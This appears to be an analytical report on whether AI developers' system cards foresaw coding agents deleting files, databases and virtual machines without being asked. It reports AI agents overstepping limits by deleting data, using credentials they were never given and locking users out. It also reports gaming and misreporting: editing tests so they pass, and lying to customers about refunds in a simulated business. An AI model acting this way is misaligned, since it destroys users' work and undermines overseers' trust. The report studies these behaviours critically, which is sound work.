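# Did developers' pre-release disclosures anticipate overeager coding agents?

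## Pre-release disclosures, overeager actions and what counts as a warning

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes at or near a model's release. It describes the model's behavior in testing, the faults the developer knows of and the safeguards in place. Some developers call it a model card, and "card" here means either. Many recent cards cover coding agents, which are language models that work on software by running commands and editing files themselves, in a loop. Some of these cards describe agents doing things nobody asked for. Users have also reported such behavior after release, and the question is how well the cards anticipated it.

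OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, briefly describes a session inside the company in which a user authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a server). The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find machines with those names, so it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. Two weeks later, the founder of an AI startup posted that the same model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, one of several such complaints in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* treated the card as having documented the behavior. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding-agent team, attributed the deletions to an "honest mistake" by the model, in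 a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). If the deletions were mistakes, a warning about excess initiative did not straightforwardly predict them, and whether it counts as anticipating them depends on how the terms are defined.

### Who writes a card, and when

OpenAI describes its system card as a report of its work to understand and reduce a model's risks before deployment. The developer writes and publishes the card, which includes findings from outside testers. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both have sections in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

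Cards usually come out on launch day or close to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February, the day that model launched. For GPT-5.6, the June card accompanied a limited preview for a small group of partners, a second card followed on 9 July for the general release, and in August OpenAI issued a further document for updated versions of the models. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised some plots in the preview card one day after it appeared, and the web version of the July card has a change log.

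Developers largely choose what goes into a card. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated deployment with Sol, the flagship, but not with the two smaller models released alongside it. It graded misbehavior on a severity scale that it says is not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards. In its tests for accidental overwriting of data, it dropped the extra cautionary prompting it had used before. Each choice is defensible, but together they make it hard to track one behavior from card to card. Developers also decide how much space each topic gets. In the July card, about three of roughly eighty pages discuss misbehaving coding agents, and most of the rest cover biology, cybersecurity and resistance to misuse.

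When a card does not mention a behavior, a reader usually cannot tell whether the developer tested for it and did not find it, never tested for it, or found it and left it out.

### How a coding agent acts

A coding agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and permissions. OpenAI's harness is Codex, and Anthropic makes one called Claude Code for its Claude models.

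The user types a request, such as to repair a failing test. The harness passes it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, very often a shell command (a line of text that the computer executes). The harness checks the call against its permission rules, then runs it, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. Whatever the command prints goes back to the model, which generates the next call, and this repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished. The model can access files only through the harness, so the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the permissions.

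The most important of these permissions is the sandbox, an enforced limit on which files and networks the agent can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that by default Codex may read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands inside the sandbox, but needs the user's approval for anything outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a stricter read-only mode for users who want to plan without changing anything. In full-access mode, commands run without a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that this mode has "no rules enforced by the environment", though they note that the model's training to obey policy still applies.

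A sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, but it does little to protect the files inside it. An agent with permission to edit those files can still overwrite unsaved work.

Claude Code used to rely more on asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, and users accepted 93% of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Users could instead set up a sandbox or start the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off every approval prompt. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, a separate model that judges each risky action before it runs. Auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

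A card mainly describes a model, whereas an incident involves someone using a model in a particular harness with particular settings, so the two are not directly comparable. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the same model overstepped far more often in some harnesses than in others.

### What makes an action overeager

An agent is overeager when it goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed while doing a harmless task. In one case Anthropic gives from its internal incident log, an employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the employee may have meant only the local ones. In another, an employee wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. GPT-5.6 Sol did something very similar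 with the virtual machines.

Overeager actions need not be destructive, if "destructive" means deleting, overwriting or corrupting data in a way that may not be reversible. For example, an agent that copies a password file to another machine to get past an error doesn't destroy any data. Deleting a database is destructive, but it isn't overeager if the user asked the agent to delete that database.

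Qu and colleagues offer a formal version:

$$\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \,\land\, \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \,\lor\, \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

*A* is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, and Σ is the state of the environment, meaning its files, processes and network connections. An operation *op* is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either changes Σ or reads from a location listed as sensitive, such as the folder that holds login keys. The paper's example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks like junk but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. *A* includes deleting the two junk files but not deleting `.env.old`, even though the prompt never mentions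 that file.

The word "implicitly" causes most of the difficulty. People rarely list what an agent must leave alone, so the boundary of *A* is a matter of judgment on which reasonable users will differ. The formula is also broader than its name suggests. Read literally, it covers a typo that deletes the wrong folder, since nobody authorized that either.

Comparing warnings with incidents requires separating plain errors from overeager actions. In a plain error, the agent attempts something within its task and gets it wrong, or misjudges how far a command reaches. Willison (2025) quoted a clear case from December 2025, in which Claude Code ran a command to delete three folders named `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, with a stray `~/` at the end that refers to the user's entire home directory. Nothing in the command suggests that Claude Code judged the home directory to be in the way. A model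 trained never to deliberately exceed its task could still make this error.

Attacks and misuse are easier to distinguish from overeager actions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a web page or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions. In misuse, the user wants the harm. An overeager action involves no hostile person and looks like ordinary problem-solving carried too far, which is part of why Anthropic finds it tricky to catch.

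Anthropic and OpenAI use "misaligned" differently, which can mislead a reader comparing their documents. Anthropic reserves the word for a model that pursues a goal of its own, and lists overeager behavior separately. OpenAI uses "misaligned behavior" as a broad category and attributes most of it, in coding, to overeagerness and to reading the user's instructions too permissively. Only the top level of OpenAI's severity scale corresponds to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not observed GPT-5.6 Sol acting at that level.

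Real mishaps do not always respect these distinctions. In 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a company named PocketOS, together with the backups stored alongside it. The Blaze quoted the explanation that the agent produced afterwards. It had deleted a storage volume that it took to belong to staging, the test copy of the system, and had never checked whether the live system used the same volume. Deleting a volume that nobody had asked it to delete was overeager. The belief that only staging would suffer was a plain error, and it turned a nuisance into a disaster. (A model's account of its own reasons is text generated after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a log of commands would be.)

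A workable test for mixed cases is whether the loss would still have occurred without the agent's unrequested decision. At PocketOS it would not have, so the case counts as overeagerness, although a warning about overeagerness would have covered only half of what went wrong.

### Three grades of warning

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent, running without a sandbox, deletes a folder of database backups that the user never mentioned. The following three invented sentences might have appeared in that model's card.

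> Coding agents can make mistakes, including mistakes that cause loss of data.

This warning is general. It doesn't describe a specific behavior, and it would apply to any company's agent. No record of good conduct could show it to be false. A user could respond by keeping backups, but that was sensible even without the warning.

> In testing, this model sometimes deleted files that the user had not asked it to delete.

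A behavior-level warning identifies a kind of unrequested action that the model tends to take. It is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it gives a buyer a reason to prefer one model over another. But the user still doesn't know when to watch for that action, and nobody reads every command in a session of several hours.

> When a cleanup request does not list what to remove, this model sometimes deletes backups, chiefly in sessions without a sandbox.

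A situation-level warning adds the trigger, the target or the settings under which the action occurs. This one includes all three, and each suggests a precaution, namely listing the files, moving the backups and turning the sandbox on. It is the most useful of the three sentences and also the riskiest to publish, because if the next incident involves source code in a sandboxed session, the developer will have directed its users to the wrong precautions.

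A card may describe a single striking session without making any claim about how the model generally behaves. However detailed, such an anecdote is not a behavior-level warning, which requires the developer to present the action as a tendency of the model. When a developer does state the tendency and uses an anecdote to illustrate it, the details still come from one session and may not reflect the conditions under which the behavior usually occurs.

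### Which warnings count

A disclosure counts as a warning only if the developer published it before the incident and it concerned the model involved. Each condition excludes more disclosures than one might expect.

Developers revise cards, so the relevant date is when they added the sentence in question. A sentence added after an incident is a response to it, even if the cover page has an earlier date. The incident must also be dated separately from the complaint, which can appear days after the loss. In the Indian Express story, the deletion happened on 10 July, according to the founder's post of 13 July. That was one day after the July card and two weeks after the preview card.

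A warning must be about the specific model, so one in the card for GPT-5.5 does not count for GPT-5.6, and one based on tests of Sol alone is at best a hint about the smaller models in its family. Warnings about a harness do not count either. The word "dangerously" in the Claude Code option is blunt and was visible to every user, but it applies equally to whichever model is running and so gives no information about how any particular model tends to behave.

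Judging the cards requires counting the misses (incidents without a warning) and the warnings that no incident followed, as well as the incidents that had a matching warning. Suppose there are twelve models. Eight have cards that warn of unrequested deletions, and users of four of them later report such a deletion. The other four cards lack the warning, and users of two of those models also report a deletion. Four of the six incidents followed a warning, but half the models in each group had an incident, so the warnings would not have helped a buyer tell the riskier models from the safer ones.

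Both are hard to count. Users do not report every loss, and a model with few users may produce no public incident however badly it behaves. A good warning may also prevent the incident that would have confirmed it. So a warning that no reported incident followed is not necessarily a false alarm, though it should still be counted. The cause of a reported incident can also be uncertain. The Indian Express cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault in the July reports, since many other things affect how an AI system behaves.

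Wide use also makes matches more likely. If a model wrongly deletes something in one session out of every 100,000 (an invented rate), a million sessions will produce about ten deletions, and one may well affect somebody with a large following. Almost any behavior-level warning about a widely used agent will eventually match an incident, so a match at that level is weak evidence of foresight. A match on the trigger, the target or the settings is much less likely to happen by chance.

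## What developers wrote about overeager agents, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both began by treating an agent as something an attacker might turn against its user. Over the next year or so, they added passages about agents that cause trouble without an attacker, and by early 2026 each had a separate heading for the subject. Their documents don't show whether Google, xAI, Meta or the firms that build coding products on other companies' models warned anyone.

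### Attackers first

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer from screenshots by moving the cursor and typing. It named this skill computer use in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and published the model's card as the *Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic's testers looked for ways people could abuse the skill, and listed mass account creation, mass distribution of content, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling. Anthropic also warned of prompt injection. As precautions, it recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, a restricted set of websites and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks.

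Anthropic wrote nothing there about the model doing things that neither the user nor an attacker wanted. The closest it came was a remark that Claude's reliability on computer tasks was "not yet on par with human performance", which is a general warning at most. The omission is easier to understand because the agent failed most of its tasks, and people would notice that long before they noticed overeagerness. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of everyday computer work, against about 72% for people.

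Anthropic tested the model's "autonomous capabilities" by measuring how well it solved software engineering problems. It treated this skill as an early sign that a future model might be able to operate dangerously on its own. The test doesn't show whether a model stays within the limits of a request.

Anthropic was more candid in a blog post about the research, *Developing a computer use model*. It called computer use "slow and often error-prone" and described two "amusing errors" Claude made while Anthropic was recording the launch demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In the other, it broke off from a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Stopping the recording was destructive, but it was an accident, not overeager behavior. Both errors are anecdotes, so the blog post also contains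 only a general warning.

The precautions in the addendum would also have helped against an overeager agent, since a virtual machine limits the damage whatever the cause. But Anthropic recommended them as protection against prompt injection, so a user whose agent visited only trusted sites had little reason to take them.

This way of framing the risk lasted about a year. In its February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic again assessed computer use only for malicious users and prompt injection. OpenAI did much the same for coding in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (15 September 2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 built for agentic coding. "Deleting all files on a computer or in a database" appears there as an example of what a successful prompt injection could cause. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the model would not delete files unless an attacker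 was involved. OpenAI also wrote that it had trained the model to "adhere precisely to instructions".

The closest that addendum comes to a warning is its description of the sandbox. OpenAI wrote that the sandbox confines edits to the user's current project, which prevents "unauthorized modifications" elsewhere and avoids "unintended consequences". OpenAI thereby concedes that the agent might make such modifications on its own. But the passage describes the harness, so it doesn't count as a warning about GPT-5-Codex.

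In the same month, Anthropic was still using "agentic safety" in this narrower sense. The chapter with that title in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers malicious coding and prompt injection. Reward hacking (cheating on a task to earn a better score in training) and alignment have separate chapters, and the alignment chapter includes Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code in pilot use.

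### Shortcuts and initiative in Claude models

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains a warning about the model's own conduct, in a chapter called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". Programmers write tests, short programs that check whether other code works, and they often ask an agent to change the code until the tests pass. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that returned the value a test expected without solving the general problem, and sometimes edited the test to match the code's output.

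Anthropic reported that the model usually tried several general solutions first and took the shortcut after repeated failures, particularly when the tests contradicted one another or a general solution could not handle an unusual input. The model often labeled the special case in a code comment.

Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Its user testing had missed the problem, which was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic then made the problem less frequent but did not claim to have removed it. The company advised users to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing on one file, comments that mention a particular test, and unexpected changes to test files.

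That is a situation-level warning, and probably the most usable one that either company wrote in 2025, but it only partly concerns overeagerness. Returning a canned value means doing less than the user asked. Editing the tests is an overstep, since a request to fix the code rarely includes permission to change the standard the code has to meet, but the user can usually recover the old version. The passage does not cover an agent deleting a database.

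Three months later, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with a section on "high-agency behavior". Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 seemed "more willing than prior models to take initiative on its own in agentic contexts". Most of the section is about whistleblowing. When a test scenario involved serious wrongdoing by the users and the operator's standing instructions encouraged bold action, Opus 4 frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In the printed example, the model was working for a simulated drug company and found evidence of falsified trial data. It wrote to regulators and copied in a media outlet before the user could step in.

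Anthropic recommended caution with such instructions "in contexts that could appear ethically questionable". This is also a situation-level warning with usable advice, but few people who ask an agent to repair a website will encounter those conditions.

Near the end of the section, among the "subtler and more benign" signs of the same initiative, Anthropic mentioned a default tendency to do "a broad cleanup of some piece of code" when the request was for one specific change. This is the remark that matters to most programmers. The word "default" means that the behavior did not depend on anyone asking for boldness. Behavior-level is the fairer grade for this disclosure. Anthropic arguably also named the trigger, a request for a single change, but that describes a large share of all coding requests and wouldn't help a user decide when to be on guard. Anthropic gave no advice about the tendency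 and did not suggest that the cleanup ever destroyed anything.

Anthropic did give buyers one useful comparison. It ran 414 simulated conversations with each of several models and used a classifier to find those in which the model took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly prompted. The classifier flagged 58 conversations for Opus 4, 45 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36 for Sonnet 4. The scenarios were deliberately provocative, so these counts don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. But they do suggest that the warning about initiative applied to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4, which was released alongside it.

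### "Clean the folder"

OpenAI's first substantial passage on the subject is in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 18 November 2025, under the heading "Avoid data-destructive actions". OpenAI warned that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can "mask dangerous operations", and it listed four commands:

- `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation.
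- `git clean -xfd` deletes every file in a project that Git, the most common version-control system, is not tracking, including files that the user has told Git to ignore.
- `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user has not yet committed, meaning saved to the project's history.
- `push --force` replaces the history on the shared server with the agent's version.

With each of these, a user who wants only light tidying can lose work they never mentioned in the instruction. For example, files that Git ignores often include local settings and passwords that exist nowhere else.

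OpenAI wrote that instructions like the one to clean the folder can mask these commands. It did not say that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or any other model, tends to run the commands when given such instructions, so on a strict reading the line is not a warning about the model.

In the next paragraph, under "Mitigation", OpenAI wrote that it had noticed its Codex models tried to destroy data more often when they came across changes the user had made during the run. For example, a user might correct a line in a file the agent is working on, and the agent, finding a change it did not make, might undo the correction. To train against this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

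This is a situation-level warning because it names both a behavior and a trigger. It has some weaknesses as a guide to the new model. OpenAI described Codex models in general and then a remedy, so readers have to infer from a test score how much of the tendency remained. OpenAI also described training for conflicting edits but none for vague cleanup requests, the risk it had opened with. The section contains no advice for users, though the warning implies that they should commit their work before starting the agent and avoid editing its files while it runs.

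OpenAI introduced the passage between 15 September 2025, when the GPT-5-Codex addendum contained nothing similar, and 18 November. It probably first appeared in the November card, because OpenAI wrote there that it had developed a new test to check whether the training worked.

OpenAI also ran that test on GPT-5-Codex, which scored lower at avoiding destructive actions than either of its two successors. The addendum for GPT-5-Codex, released two months earlier in September, had not mentioned destructive actions. OpenAI may not have known about the weakness then, as it apparently had no such test. Even so, a user who took the omission as a good sign would have been wrong.

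OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in the GPT-5.3-Codex card of February 2026, still describing the test as new. It added only that it had given the command-line version of Codex extra instructions so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. The passage also became more prominent. In November it came after sections on malware and prompt injection, and in February it was the only item in the chapter on risks specific to the model.

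Still, copied text is weak evidence that OpenAI examined the new model's behavior. A reader of the February card can't tell whether OpenAI had seen GPT-5.3-Codex revert anyone's edits or had just kept a paragraph about earlier models. It seems fair to count the paragraph as a situation-level warning, since OpenAI published it under that model's name, but with less confidence than the November original.

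### "Overly agentic" models in 2026

Anthropic settled on a name for the problem at about the same time. Its February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a section called "Reward hacking and overly agentic actions", part of which covers models that operate programs through the screen. Five months earlier, the corresponding section for Sonnet 4.5 was called just "Reward hacking". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between those two models and described it in the card's abstract as "broadly well-aligned" with "low rates of undesirable behavior", which is too general for a single incident to refute or for a user to act on.

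The plainest statement of a tendency comes from a separate Anthropic report, also from February, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model was at times "overly agentic or eager" when coding or operating a computer, and took risky actions without asking permission. This behavior-level warning names settings, but they hardly narrow it down, because coding and operating a computer are nearly everything a coding agent does. "Risky" is also vague, and could mean anything from installing an unfamiliar package to wiping a disk.

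Examples have reached the public mostly through retellings of the card. In the video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Claudius Papirus recounts cases in which the model used credentials nobody had given it for the task. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post, also mentions credentials, and adds deleted files and unauthorized emails from Anthropic's internal pilot. These accounts are second-hand and overlap only on the credentials, so the deletions deserve less weight. If both are accurate, Anthropic backed up a stated tendency with concrete cases, which it did not do for Opus 4's cleanup habit.

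Some of Anthropic's clearest advice in the card concerned a different kind of misconduct. Andon Labs, an outside company, tested Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The model colluded with competitors on prices and lied to customers about refunds. It had been told that it would be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year. Anthropic was not certain that this wording caused the behavior, but it cautioned developers to take more care with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximize a narrow measure of success.

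This warning is about a specific kind of situation, and a developer can follow it in a minute by rewriting a prompt. It is less clear whether the warning carries over to coding. The natural equivalent would be an instruction to get every test to pass by any means, and the advice would then be close to what Anthropic had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. But lying about refunds is different enough from deleting somebody's files that a user could reasonably miss the connection.

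Anthropic's advice on whistleblowing also became firmer. In May 2025 it had asked for caution with certain instructions. For Opus 4.6 it recommended against deploying the model at all where it would have powerful tools and might see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. It had found few cases, all involving large organizations deliberately concealing serious harm.

The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a figure for destructive behavior in Opus 4.6. An unofficial summary of that card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives the rate of destructive actions on production systems (the live ones that customers use) as 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. If that is right, the 8.2% figure is more informative than the phrase "overly agentic". But it could only warn people who used Opus 4.6 after the later card came out, which was too late for anyone who had adopted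 the model in February. OpenAI's score for GPT-5-Codex also came late, two months after that model's release.

By July Anthropic was summarizing its findings by comparison with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in the executive summary. Readers who want to know which old concerns still apply have to go back through the earlier cards, and Anthropic had by then moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in less than six months.

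### Whether the warnings became more specific

The disclosures did not become steadily more specific. For the cards whose passages are detailed enough to compare, the table lists the unrequested action, the circumstances in which the developer said it occurs, and any related advice.

| Date | Model | Unrequested action | Circumstances | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | None | None | Isolation, but only against attackers |
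| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Edits tests to make them pass | Repeated failures, contradictory tests | What to ask for, what to watch for |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cleans up more code than asked | Any narrow request | None |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Locks users out, alerts outsiders | Apparent wrongdoing plus a prompt to be bold | Care with such prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | None | None | Isolation by default, mainly against attackers |
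| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Destroys data | User edits files during the run | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Destroys data | User edits files during the run | None |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Deceives others, fixes prices | Prompt to maximize one narrow measure | Care with such prompts |

The fullest entry, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also the earliest that contains a real warning. Later entries differ mainly in the harm involved. The worst case was an altered test in February 2025 and lost data by November. The advice did not improve to match, and neither Codex card that names the danger includes advice for users on what to do about it.

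How specific a warning is seems to depend on how the developer found the behavior. Anthropic could specify when Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited tests because its classifiers had picked out the relevant training transcripts. OpenAI could link destructive actions to user edits because it had observed Codex models at work. The Opus 4 card presents the model's cleanup behavior as part of a broad pattern of increased initiative and describes it in similarly broad terms.

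Publicity about incidents doesn't explain the changes very well. Widely reported deletions by coding agents began in July 2025, after Anthropic had already published its warnings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. OpenAI's September addendum came out two months after the first reports and still mentioned deletion only as the work of attackers. The November passage followed the reports, and OpenAI may well have had them in mind, but the reason it gave was its own models' behavior. The trigger it named, edits made during a run, makes that believable, because someone reading many transcripts would notice agents reverting such edits. A news story about a lost database would more naturally prompt a warning about databases. Anthropic's "overly agentic" heading is harder to judge, since it appeared after half a year of such stories.

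Changes in the models are at least as plausible a cause. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to keep working on a single task across millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). An agent that works longer has more chances to do something nobody asked for, and the user is more likely to change the same files in the meantime. If changes in the models were a cause, longer tasks probably contributed to both the incidents and the warnings, so the order in which they appeared is weak evidence that either caused the other.

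## Scored tests of destructive actions

OpenAI copied its warning about destructive actions from one card to the next, but printed a new overwrite-avoidance score beside it for each model. The score is the share of test cases in which a model works on a coding task without destroying the user's changes. It lets a buyer compare a new model with the last one even when the warning is the same.

### A task with a conflict built in

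OpenAI has published only a few sentences about how the test works. They imply roughly this sequence:

1. The agent receives a coding task and a workspace to do it in.
2. The test puts a user's changes, and sometimes other data, into that workspace where they get in the way of the agent's work.
3. The agent carries on with the task.
4. A grader checks whether the changes survived. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also reported how often the agent both preserved the changes and completed the task correctly.

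In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the changes as "adversarially injected". This seems to mean that the test's designers chose changes likely to cause trouble, since the description mentions no attacker giving the agent orders.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to rename a setting throughout a project. Partway through, the user corrects a value in a file the agent has already edited. When the agent returns to the file and finds a line it did not write, it can work around the line or ask about it. If it instead replaces the whole file with its own version, it erases the correction and fails the test.

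The cards don't specify the number of cases, the agent's permissions, the size of the changes at stake, or whether losing one line counts the same as losing a file.

### What raised the scores

| Model | Score | First reported | Relevant measures OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 | Training with simulated user edits |
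| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 | The same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | February 2026 | The same training, plus extra prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | March 2026 | Training to undo only its own work |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 | Training to undo only its own work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 | Training to avoid overwrites, no extra prompting |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 | As for Sol |
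| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 | As for Sol |

The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. OpenAI had already trained earlier models with simulated user edits, so those edits don't readily explain the jump. It had described this training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2-Codex, whose score rose by only 0.01.

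The only additional measure OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex was the Codex instruction to clarify conflicting edits with the user. In the July card, OpenAI confirmed that it had used extra prompting in its earlier evaluations as well as in the released product, so the prompting probably explains part of the jump. It is impossible to tell how much, because GPT-5.3-Codex was also a different model and OpenAI may have improved the training without mentioning it.

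The effect of the training is just as hard to isolate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had the training, scored five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had scored four points higher than GPT-5-Codex, and OpenAI described no such training for either model. A cleaner test would compare the same model with and without the training, but neither card includes that comparison.

Whether the improvement came from training or prompting matters to users because the effects of training stay with the model in any harness, while the extra instructions were part of OpenAI's own. Someone running GPT-5.3-Codex in a different harness may therefore have had a less careful agent than the 0.88 score suggests. But users of other harnesses could have added a similar instruction themselves as an easy precaution.

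The small changes in score after February probably mean little. OpenAI called GPT-5.4 Thinking "approximately on par" with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 0.88 in the July card, which used a more recent snapshot of the model. Since one model's score can change by 0.02 between cards, a gap that small between different models is not a reason to choose one over the other.

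### Asking an agent to undo its work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced a second test. It warned that destructive actions can be "particularly prevalent" in tasks that involve deletion, such as reverting files and cleaning up, when users or other agents are changing the same workspace. The warning thus specifies both the kind of task and the circumstances. It is worded as a warning about agents in general, but the scores beside it show how particular models behaved.

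In this test, the agent works through a long session and then has to undo its own changes while leaving a simulated user's changes in place. OpenAI reports two results without defining them. "User work preserved" most naturally means the share of cases in which all the user's changes survived. "Perfect reversion" is presumably the share in which the agent also undid all of its own changes.

| Model | Overwrite avoidance | User work preserved | Perfect reversion |
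|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex looks much safer than its predecessor on the original test and less safe on the new one. The scores appear to mean that it left the user's changes alone in 88% of cases during ordinary tasks, but in only 8% when the task was to undo something. This may be because the quickest way to undo a long session is `git reset --hard`, which discards the user's uncommitted work along with the model's. The caution that OpenAI had trained and prompted into the model did not carry over to this closely related task.

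I find this the strongest evidence against treating the overwrite-avoidance score as a measure of general carefulness.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the reassuring score on 5 February but did not publish the discouraging one until 5 March, alongside the model's successor.

The improvement in GPT-5.4 Thinking coincided with new training in which OpenAI had its agents practice reverting their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work. The link between remedy and result is more convincing here than in February. But the training closely resembles the test, so some of the gain may come from practicing that particular task.

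GPT-5.5 improved mainly at undoing its own changes. Its perfect-reversion score nearly tripled, but the share of cases in which the user's work survived rose by only four percentage points. It still lost user work in 43% of these deliberately difficult cases. When OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it also found the model more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to act as though existing work was its own.

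OpenAI gave users no advice with these results, not even the obvious precaution of committing their own work before asking an agent to undo anything. In July it left the reversion test out of the GPT-5.6 card's section on destructive actions, so readers can't tell from that section whether Sol was better or worse than GPT-5.5 at the kind of job OpenAI had singled out in March.

### The GPT-5.6 scores

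The July card gives each model two scores. The first counts cases in which the model avoided overwriting anything. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88, Sol 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. The second counts only cases in which the model also completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44 on this measure, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32.

If both rows come from the same runs, subtracting one from the other divides the cases into three outcomes:

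| Model | Changes kept, task correct | Changes kept, task wrong | Changes overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

Sol succeeded as often as GPT-5.5, but its failures were worse. Five more cases in every hundred ended in an overwrite (last column) instead of a wrong answer that left the files alone (middle column). A wrong answer usually wastes some of the user's time, while an overwrite can destroy work that exists nowhere else. The combined score shows no decline because it treats the two as equally bad.

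OpenAI reported both results accurately, describing Sol as "slightly below" GPT-5.5 on avoidance and level with it on the combined measure. But the avoidance result in the first row matters more to a user mainly worried about losing work, and Sol's failure rate there was about two-fifths higher than GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI did not specify whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra cautious prompting when it scored 0.88 in the July table. If it did, some of the five-point difference may come from testing Sol without it. Sol's score is still useful to someone who runs the model without special instructions.

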